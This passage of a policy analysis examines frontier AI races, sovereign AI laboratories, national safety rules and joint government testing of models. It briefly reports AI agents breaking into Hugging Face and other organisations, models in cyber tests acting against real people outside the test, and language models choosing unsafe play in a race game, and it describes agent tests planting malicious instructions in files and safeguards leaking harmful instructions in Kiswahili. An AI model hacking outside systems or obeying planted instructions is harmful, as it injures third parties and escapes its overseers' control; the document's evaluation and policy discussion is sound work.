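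Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held. People played unsafe about as often under a 60% cap as under a 90% cap, and their general appetite for risk, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices. The findings about rivalry come from later, exploratory analysis. The odds of a person playing unsafe were about twice as high when their rival had just done so, and this result is fairly robust.

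The finding in the paper's title is weaker. The effect of race position just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). The experiment always had two players, so it can't show how adding a third would change the results. Players also earned more from unsafe play in every round, even when both chose it, so they had a reason to be reckless even without a race.

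Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ran from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and people at 56%. Two of the models also played with three, four and five competitors, and neither changed steadily with the number:

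| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

This is weak evidence that the number of competitors doesn't matter, because changing the group size also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. It is also doubtful that the choices reflect strategy. When the researchers tested a small Alibaba model that was not one of the seven, it recalled the game's rules 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling the models to act like a cautious or a bold executive changed their unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, much more than adding competitors did.

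Neither the theory nor the experiment is enough to estimate how dangerous a real coalition laboratory would be. The models represent capability as a single number, assume that safety measures always slow development, and leave out courts, regulators, customers and staff who resign. Participants in the experiment played for small sums, and losing would have harmed no one else. The theory does give good reasons to expect that a developer with a close rival will weaken its precautions, and it identifies conditions under which this wouldn't happen. The experiment adds some evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness.

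### Mistakes, theft and the unilateralist's curse

More developers could add danger even if nobody were racing. Suppose each organisation that holds a frontier model has a probability p, over some period, of a serious accident or of losing its weights to thieves. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one of n holders has one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 14% with three developers and 34% with eight. A single theft can be enough to defeat controls on access, because the thief can copy the weights as easily as if the developer had published them.

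The holders' care matters as much as their number. Eight holders with a 2% risk each have a combined risk of about 15%, almost the same as three holders at 5% each. Newcomers are probably less careful, since they have had less time to build up their security. If a newcomer at 15% joins two established holders at 5% each, the combined risk rises from 10% to 23%. The coalition would also spread its chips over several countries, which gives thieves more buildings and staff to target.

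Thefts from different developers are unlikely to be fully independent. The same foreign intelligence service might attack all of them through the same software flaw, so they would tend to be breached together, and the combined risk would be lower than the formula gives. Stealing from a developer behind the frontier also does less harm if a better model is already free to download, so the arithmetic, like the race model, applies mainly to developers at the frontier.

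The probability p can include risks that holders accept knowingly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI to avoid falling behind a rival, and compares several powers doing this to "global Russian roulette". If three powers each accepted a 10% risk, the combined risk would be about 27%.

A related problem arises even when every developer is careful and means well. Suppose several developers can each release, on their own, a system that would do more harm than good. Their estimates of its effects differ, and it takes only one overly optimistic developer for the system to be released. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each developer independently has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release to be beneficial, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% with three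 developers and 75% with eight.

Developers can avoid the curse by deferring to each other. If the three released the system only when two of them agreed, the chance of a harmful release would fall to 7%. This rule would also block some good releases, and giving every developer a veto would block many. In practice, developers decide alone, so Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview gave defenders only a few months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

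### What more developers would be good for

The best argument for more frontier developers is that they make it harder for anyone to hold too much power. The United States already has several, but one government has power over all of them, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June. Another developer in California would do little to limit a government that abused its position, but one in Paris or Toronto would be beyond that government's control. The race models don't account for where a developer is based.

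A rough calculation can compare this benefit with the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country with frontier developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. Suppose also that a government with no rival at the frontier has a 20% chance of badly abusing its power, and that with several frontier governments, such abuse succeeds only if each independently decides to join in.

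| Countries at the frontier | Accident | Unchecked abuse | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.2% | 19% |

On these figures, a second country with frontier developers makes the world much safer, and a third makes it slightly more dangerous. The United States and China are the first two, so a coalition would be the third. But many people in Canada or the Netherlands would not accept China as a check on the United States. If only a democratic rival counts as a check, while Chinese developers can still cause accidents, the coalition would reduce the combined risk from 28% today to 18%.

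The answer therefore depends on which governments one trusts and how much worse one considers an accident that kills everyone than a tyranny. Someone who considers the accident far worse should be much more reluctant to add a developer. The calculation also understates the risks from the coalition, because allied governments could abuse AI together, and a new frontier power might use it against its own citizens.

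Another reason to want more developers is defence. If one government used frontier AI to break into other countries' systems, countries with comparable models could find and fix their own flaws faster, which would limit the harm. A hosted model from a third country would help almost as much for as long as they had access to it.

More developers might also spread safety expertise. People learn how frontier models go wrong mostly by training them, and most people who have done so work for a few American and Chinese companies. A coalition laboratory could give several hundred more people this experience, and some of them would later advise regulators or teach. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing reduces the time and effort available for safety research. By Gan's figures, safety researchers would have about a quarter as much time in a racing industry as under a common rule.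 A coalition that sped up the race would have to add many researchers to make up for that, and Leicht wants to hire most of his researchers from American companies, where some presumably already work on safety.

Proposals to limit the number of developers also raise concerns about power. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Those companies do stand to benefit from the claim that newcomers are dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues published their model in 2013, well before any of today's AI companies had such profits to protect.

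### Whether a public laboratory would race less

Developers owned by governments might race less than those owned by shareholders. A private developer mostly considers its own losses, but a government also has to consider the harm a catastrophe would do to its citizens. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers took social losses into account. A coalition of 30 governments would bear a larger share of the losses from any disaster than a company would, and it would not face pressure from the stock market after a slow year.

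Public owners could also share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds profit-sharing to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If all developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, they mind losing less and enmity falls. For three teams with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, if each pledges half its winnings to causes that its rivals regard as 60% as good as winning themselves, enmity drops to about 0.63 and the chance of disaster drops from 75% to 61%.

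Only the expected winner's promise to share helps much, because the runner-up has to be content with losing. If American developers stay ahead, a coalition's promise to share would do little, but an American promise to share with the coalition's members, such as assured access, could make the race safer. A reliable deal would lower the allies' enmity and their need to build, though after June it may be hard to convince them that a deal is reliable.

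Leicht's design would undo much of the advantage of public ownership. Putting founders in charge and keeping officials out of the technical work is probably the best way to reach the frontier, but it leaves decisions about speed to people hired to catch up. If the project alone paused for six months, it would fall behind and fail at its purpose. Governments have also raced each other before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their publicly owned nuclear weapons programmes.

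Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but a coalition made from Mistral and Cohere would add a developer to the frontier, because neither firm is there now. It would help to merge the coalition with an existing frontier developer instead. The allies would bring money, electricity and chip-making equipment in exchange for part of the ownership and some votes on safety. Washington would probably resist this, and it would defeat the purpose for governments that want to escape American control.

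If the coalition goes ahead on its own, it could promise in its founding treaty to catch up with the best existing AI models and never go past them. Theoretical models differ on the effect this would have. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a rival that draws level pushes the leader towards taking no precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, so a follower can catch up harmlessly if the leader is willing to limit its pace. The promise would help only if American developers believed it. The coalition would also have to know how capable their unreleased models were, and the developers have good reasons not to disclose this.

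## Whether national strategies split safety rules

A new frontier developer would worry other countries less if every developer followed the same safety rules. One fear about sovereign AI is that governments will make exceptions for developers they own or sponsor, and that other countries will then loosen their own rules to keep up. So far the written rules look fairly similar, at least outside China, but national developers often aren't covered by them or neglect them.

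### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Six of the 20 come from outside the United States and China: Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

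Each company promised to test its models for severe risks, decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below those limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company couldn't stay below them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies set their own limits, and nobody can punish a company that breaks its promise.

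In most published frameworks, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close to having it, the company guards the weights more carefully and tightens the safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks then published. Eight included conditions for halting development.

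The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade leading developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which gives them an excuse to continue whenever a rival under another government's rules does.

### What the laws require

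The EU has the strictest law for frontier models. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The most advanced models, which the law identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, have to meet extra requirements. A developer can meet them by following a code of practice published in 2025. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists four risks that every signatory has to manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

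Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that they comply.

The United States has no equivalent federal law and relies on the voluntary cooperation that followed Trump's June order. California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. New York has copied it and three other states are considering similar bills, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, while Republicans in Congress keep trying to override state rules. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Japan passed a law in 2025 that mainly promotes AI. China's rules for public AI services, in force since 2023, mostly govern what chatbots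 tell people.

| | EU | California | South Korea | Japan | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million | Safety duties above 10^26 operations | AI in general | Services offered to the public |
| Required tests | Evaluations for the four risks, usually with outside testers | Developer describes its own tests and publishes a summary | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | None | Security assessment before launch |
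| Threshold for stopping | Developer sets it, and the Commission can order withdrawal | Developer sets it and must follow its own framework | None fixed | None | Regulator can suspend a service |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Developer must have a system for monitoring and responding | No deadline | Within hours for major cybersecurity incidents |
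| Largest penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won (about $22,000), after a grace period of at least a year | None | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

The EU and California require much the same document from developers, and METR (2025) has drafted an example framework that draws on both sets of rules. The laws differ more in their penalties. For a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, roughly what Anthropic earns, the largest fine would be almost $2 billion in the EU, $1 million for a single violation in California, and about $20,000 in South Korea.

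The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* is the source for California's incident deadlines and penalties. An earlier draft set the penalty at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators also narrowed the definition of some incidents, so that developers have to report them only if someone is harmed.

None of these laws sets a fixed level of danger at which a developer must stop. California holds a company to whatever threshold it wrote for itself. The EU also starts from the company's own thresholds, but the Commission can demand access to the model, require changes or have it withdrawn. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that these powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and that a company can be fined just for refusing to supply information. According to the European Commission's *The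 Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to begin with technical talks with developers and keeps its formal powers in reserve.

The AI Office has moved quickly by the standards of a new regulator, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is also small, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety in July, according to Soares. A Pour Demain report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

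### How a national strategy can weaken the rules

A government can favour its own developer without writing an exemption, because most of these rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model. Suppose a team in South Korea's contest used the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, a third of the chips that the government rented for the first round. Over six months, at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold and about a sixteenth of South Korea's. South Korea's law would therefore apply to a large American model sold in Seoul but not to the national model.

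Basing safety duties on a model's size is reasonable while national models are weak. But size is becoming a poor guide to danger, because distillation lets developers who are behind build more capable models with less computation. The European Commission can add smaller models to its list of models with systemic risk if they are capable enough, a sensible precaution for other governments to copy. California's revenue test would be worse to copy, because it puts the fullest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million (MultiState, 2025). A laboratory funded by public grants could therefore train a very powerful model and avoid those duties.

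A second problem is that governments may have to regulate projects they sponsor. South Korea's science ministry picks and funds the national teams, and it also enforces the AI law. If a winning team broke that law, the ministry would have to fine its own project and admit that it had chosen badly. Leicht's coalition would be slightly better placed, because the European Commission would supervise the laboratory and doesn't answer to any single government. But the Commission would still be regulating a $500 billion project that EU member states badly wanted to succeed.

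Military work is easier to hide. The AI Act doesn't cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security, and defence is one of the best reasons to want a national model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses but gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026. Chatham House expects that closer ties between AI companies and armed forces will make countries more suspicious of each other.

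Even civilian safety information is shared poorly across borders. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. California requires developers to summarise the risks of models they use internally, but the summaries go confidentially to the state's emergency office, so the EU wouldn't see them.

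A country that aligns itself with one supplier may also take on that supplier's rules. Qatar and the UAE, for example, have accepted American terms that include little about how a model should behave. But aligning with a supplier isn't always bad for safety. G42, which agreed to follow American standards when Microsoft invested in it, has published one of the more detailed safety frameworks in the world. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, hadn't published a safety framework by December 2025.

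### The fight over the AI Act in 2023

The clearest case of governments trying to soften rules for their own companies came in the last weeks of negotiation over the EU AI Act. By autumn 2023 the European Parliament and member states were close to agreeing on binding duties for the developers of the largest models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models.

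France had Mistral, then a few months old, and Germany had a start-up called Aleph Alpha. Both companies lobbied against the rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral. Their argument had some merit, since a start-up with a few dozen employees can't afford the paperwork that Google can. President Macron also warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. But the duties under discussion applied mostly to the biggest models, and American companies made nearly all of those.

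The three governments lost on the main point. The deal of December 2023 put binding duties, backed by fines, on the most powerful models and lighter duties on the rest. But the governments did win some concessions. Smaller open models were exempt from much of the documentation, and the rules left the details to a code of practice that companies helped to write. Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had repeatedly heard arguments about European independence.

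Mistral's chief executive signed an industry letter in July 2025 asking for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main obligations, though Mistral also signed the Act's code of practice that summer. The EU has since delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the powers over general-purpose models. Lobbying for a national champion won delays and exceptions but didn't stop the EU from adopting the strictest frontier rules anywhere. Mistral probably could not have won those concessions alone, since large firms such as Airbus and ASML also wanted the pause.

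### Who has kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments give a rough test of whether national developers take safety less seriously. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have published a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows how the six signatories from outside the United States and China had done by December 2025.

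| Developer | Framework | Score | Promises to halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G42 (UAE) | Published | 24% | Deployment and development |
| Naver (South Korea) | Published | 10% | Deployment only |
| Cohere (Canada) | Published | 8% | Neither |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Only for AI on its own devices | Not scored | |
| Mistral (France) | None | Not scored | |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | None | Not scored | |

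Three of these six had published a framework as promised, compared with nine of the eleven American signatories and none of the three Chinese ones. The three frameworks averaged 14%, against 21% for the American ones. The highest score, Anthropic's, was only 34%. G42's score calls for some caution because SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did the scoring, had helped G42 write its framework.

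Cohere's framework, which received a low score, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, all real concerns for a company that sells to banks. It leaves out nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself because Cohere considers the research on those dangers immature. That might satisfy a customer, but not a neighbouring government worried about catastrophe.

Mistral, the only middle-power developer in the Future of Life Institute's index, came last of nine. It scored 0.33 out of 4, compared with Anthropic's 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The reviewers said that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and told the company to publish a full framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral also didn't answer the institute's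 survey, which may have lowered its score. Mistral signed the code, so it may have given the EU's AI Office documents that the public can't see. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the EU could enforce its rules.

Nationality may not be the main explanation. The American company xAI and China's DeepSeek also got failing grades. An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies, most of them American, on pledges made to the Biden administration. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes safety guidance, averaged 74%, while the other ten, including Cohere, averaged 41%. The forum's members are also richer and closer to the frontier, so the study can't separate the effect of membership from that of money. Smaller companies seem to do worse wherever they are based,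 and most national developers are small.

This matters more for more capable models. Mistral's lack of a framework is regrettable, but Chinese developers publish stronger open models. The most worrying gap is at China's Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu and had no published framework by June 2026. Three months later, CAISI judged its GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber operations. If a middle power's laboratory ever caught up, a framework like Cohere's would become a much more serious problem.

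### Dangers that sovereignty debates leave out

Stanford FSI and the Carnegie Endowment found in their June workshop and related research that discussions of sovereignty rarely cover catastrophic risks that countries share. Governments talk about dependence, foreign companies extracting value from their data, and market dominance. They tend to see engineered diseases, large cyberattacks and rogue AI agents as remote, or at least less urgent than jobs and access.

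The workshop took place on 17 June, less than a week after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, so worries about dependence were bound to be prominent. The memo also summarises invited experts' views and doesn't count how many national strategies mention these dangers. Still, the finding fits the strategies themselves. South Korea's contest judged models on benchmarks, expert opinion and usability, and Japan's Noetra describes its goals in terms of robots and factories.

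Neglecting a risk doesn't by itself split safety rules. A government that never thinks about biological weapons has no reason to write a competing standard for them. It is more likely to fund a laboratory without asking for a safety framework, which a ministry could easily fix by making publication of one a condition of the grant.

The same memo suggests that attitudes could change once widely available models cause serious harm across borders. Attacks like those on South Korea's banks this autumn may have started to change them. But fear of foreign AI could just as easily strengthen the case for a national champion, and a government in a hurry to build one is unlikely to start with safety rules.

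### The summits of 2026

Governments have tried to agree on common principles at a series of summits, but the United States and China have rarely agreed. China signed the declaration at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, did not sign the one in Seoul, and signed the one in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

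The United States and China both endorsed the non-binding declaration at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Trump visited Beijing in May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the visit as making the two governments' discussion of AI more practical. Fudan is a Chinese university writing about its own country's diplomacy, so its account is probably on the positive side.

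The July meetings were less friendly. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned at a gathering early that month that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines live together. Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in his speech on AI. Just Security, writing about China's 2025 action plan, had already noted that Beijing presents itself as a champion of international cooperation in direct opposition to American export controls. It also found that Chinese and American policies were converging in three core areas despite the rhetoric. Brookings titled its briefing for a July dialogue on AI *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

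Middle powers can't do much about this split, and it limits what they can agree on with either side. A standard from a UN process will struggle to win support in Washington, and one from an American alliance won't bind the companies that publish the strongest open models. Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach an agreement it calls the Manchester Compact, which would face the same disagreement.

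### Why different rules might not be so bad

One good reply from defenders of national strategies is that markets spread rules even when governments don't agree on them. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A global company often finds it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make a different product for each market. American developers have signed the EU code although their own government dislikes European regulation. The government of a country too small to have this effect can still refuse to buy from developers that have no published framework.

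García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, accept that rules can spread this way but think rules alone are too weak, because a foreign supplier can withdraw from a country whose government has no computing power of its own. They recommend that countries write rules together and share just enough computing power to keep essential services running during a dispute. A modest national or shared capacity would then make a safety rule easier to enforce, contrary to the usual worry that national strategies split safety rules. It wouldn't help against pressure outside AI. When Brussels announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

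Rules that differ also let governments and companies learn from each other. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that copied the best practice from other frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, well above the best actual score. Some of those practices come from low-scoring companies. Cohere, last overall, had the clearest method for prioritizing risks, and xAI gave the most detailed account of how somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon. But no company had adopted all of these practices, and some had weakened their frameworks without explaining why. Trial and error is also a bad way to deal with accidents that nobody can undo.

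The third reply is that a single standard might be bad, especially if one power wrote it. An American standard today would presumably resemble the voluntary promises American companies have been loosening, and a Chinese one would focus more on political content than on loss of control. The EU could enforce its stricter rules this summer only because it hadn't waited for the United States. Someone who thinks the leading developers are careless should welcome a few governments being free to set stricter rules.

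Countries' freedom to set their own rules is most useful for thresholds and penalties, where a stricter country does others no harm, and much less useful for incident reports. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can break into a company in Lyon the same afternoon, and the French authorities gain nothing from using a different reporting form. The EU and California already require reports within similar periods, so they could start by sending each other copies, although California would have to change its confidentiality rules before it could share some of its reports.

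## Whether countries can test frontier models together

Evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, can warn governments of problems before the public gets the model, while incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. Few countries have enough specialists to test every important model themselves, so it makes sense to share the work. A network of government evaluators has done this since 2024. It has made progress on testing methods but has no authority over what developers release.

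### The network and its members

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through an AI security institute or a government office with a similar job. China, which publishes the strongest open models, isn't a member, and neither are India, Brazil or the Gulf states.

The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. NIST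 (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says that CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. That is normal for a government, but it shows that the network is a forum for national agencies and has no independent authority.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024 and two larger exercises in 2025. The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the last exercise.

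*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second test, which compared how well safeguards work in different languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Malay. Singapore ran all the language tests on its own platform, and other members judged the answers in languages their staff spoke. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

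The third test covered agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 148 tasks from public benchmarks and ten that Kenya wrote about scams such as phishing and impersonation, all translated from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a file that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. A third group made innocent requests that were easy to get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agents' tools were simulated, so failures caused no real harm.

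One closed model and one open model acted as the agents. Two other models judged the results, and people checked those judgments. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government that relied on automated scoring could conclude that a model was safe in those languages when it wasn't.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than anything else. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Repeating each task up to five times made the results more certain, but further attempts added little.

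The testers also found that models are inconsistent. On the easier benchmark, the two models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% and 57% of the tasks. The way an institute counts successes can therefore change its conclusion. If a model succeeds at a task on 20% of attempts, an institute that reports the average will give a score of 20%. One that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works will count it as solved 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89). The 89% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20% figure to a company that needs the model to work reliably.

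*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says these exercises aimed to improve testing, not to rank models. It identifies the models only by letters, so a minister couldn't use it to decide whether to buy a particular one.

### Who does the testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own in the later exercises. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

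Kenya's role grew from judging Kiswahili answers to writing new tasks, but the lead institute still ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to do more, though Canada, as a rich country, could presumably have paid for the computing. Whatever the reason, a country that only writes or translates tasks can't repeat the test when the next model comes out. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

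No joint exercise was found after the one published in July 2025. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together a year later, but that project involved only two governments, both of which already had strong testing teams.

### The first guidance

The network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) (the initials are the network's) tells outside evaluators how to run automated tests, in which software, often another model, grades the answers:

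1. Decide what the test is for, and define exactly what ability it should measure.
2. Choose existing benchmarks that measure it. They should be hard enough to separate the best models, and the models should not have trained on the answers.
3. Grade every model by the same rules, but let the prompts vary if the aim is to find out the most each model can do.
4. Check the automated grades against human judgement on a sample.
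5. Keep records of every change, and look for errors before trusting the score.

This is sensible advice, and a new institute could save months by following it. But the document leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of how much it helps a person do something harmful, and guidance on interpreting results. A government would need these parts most to decide whether a frontier model was too dangerous. The network plans further guidance, with agents as a priority, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute.

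### Where joint testing breaks down

Even perfect testing methods are of limited use if testers can't get the model before its release, and governments mostly depend on the developer's goodwill for that access. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the June order arrived, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, when the model was three months old and Anthropic had already released its successor.

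Testers also need somewhere safe to run a dangerous model. In July 2026 Britain's institute found that models in its cyber tests had acted against real people outside the test. AISI (2026) calls the incident serious, although it caused no harm. Institutes with less money and experience would probably find containment harder still. They could leave the model on the developer's servers and test it over the internet, which also keeps the weights from being copied to ten more places. But then the developer could see the secret test questions, and the testers couldn't examine the model's internal workings.

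Governments sometimes have good reason not to share test results, because a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals as well as to other governments. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's institute and published by the country's innovation department (ISED), argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods. It would hold back data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That seems right for publication, but allied governments need those results most, so they would have to exchange them privately. In February 2026, the network still listed what to share as an open question in AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

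Developers may also want a say in what evaluators publish. Anthropic's October 2026 update on independent evaluators describes one compromise, in which Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Governments could ask for similar terms, plus the right to show the full report to other members of the network.

The last difficulty is that nobody has to act on what the testers find. Britain's institute can warn ministers but can't stop a release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June didn't include a way to stop one either, though his administration soon found one in export law. The EU can withdraw a model from its market, which is the closest any member comes to an obligation to act, but the network has no agreed procedure for passing a worrying result to Brussels.

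### Importers, builders and users of open models

A country's strategy for getting AI also affects what it can test and when.

| | Importer | Builder | User of open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access before release | The developer and its government decide | Yes, to its own model | Rarely |
| Safe place to test | Often the developer's servers | Its own laboratory | Its own servers, with no need to protect the weights |
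| Freedom to share results | Limited by the developer's terms | Its own choice, with reasons to refuse | Complete |
| Power to act on a bad result | Refuse to buy or allow the model | Delay its own release | Warn users and stop using it |

Importers have the least control over access, but they want to test the models that matter most. Large importers have some leverage because they can make testing a condition of a contract. In an assured-access deal, they could ask for the right to test each new version before their hospitals and banks use it.

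A country that builds its own model can invite others to test it at any time, but it would also have more to hide. A laboratory trying to catch up with OpenAI would be unlikely to want American officials examining its unreleased model, and its government might not want the world to know that an expensive project had produced something unsafe. Testing by a partner country would be more convincing than testing by the builder's own institute, and a coalition that asked for public money could require partner testing in its founding treaty.

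Joint testing is scientifically easiest for countries that use open models, because each can run the same model itself. This is how Britain, Australia and the EU were able to run identical tests in 2025. But most institutes can download the weights only when everyone else can, so a bad result comes too late to prevent the release. Defenders can still use the results to decide what to prepare for. If a developer hosts its model for a few weeks before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, a warning during that time might make a difference.

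### Britain's institute after June

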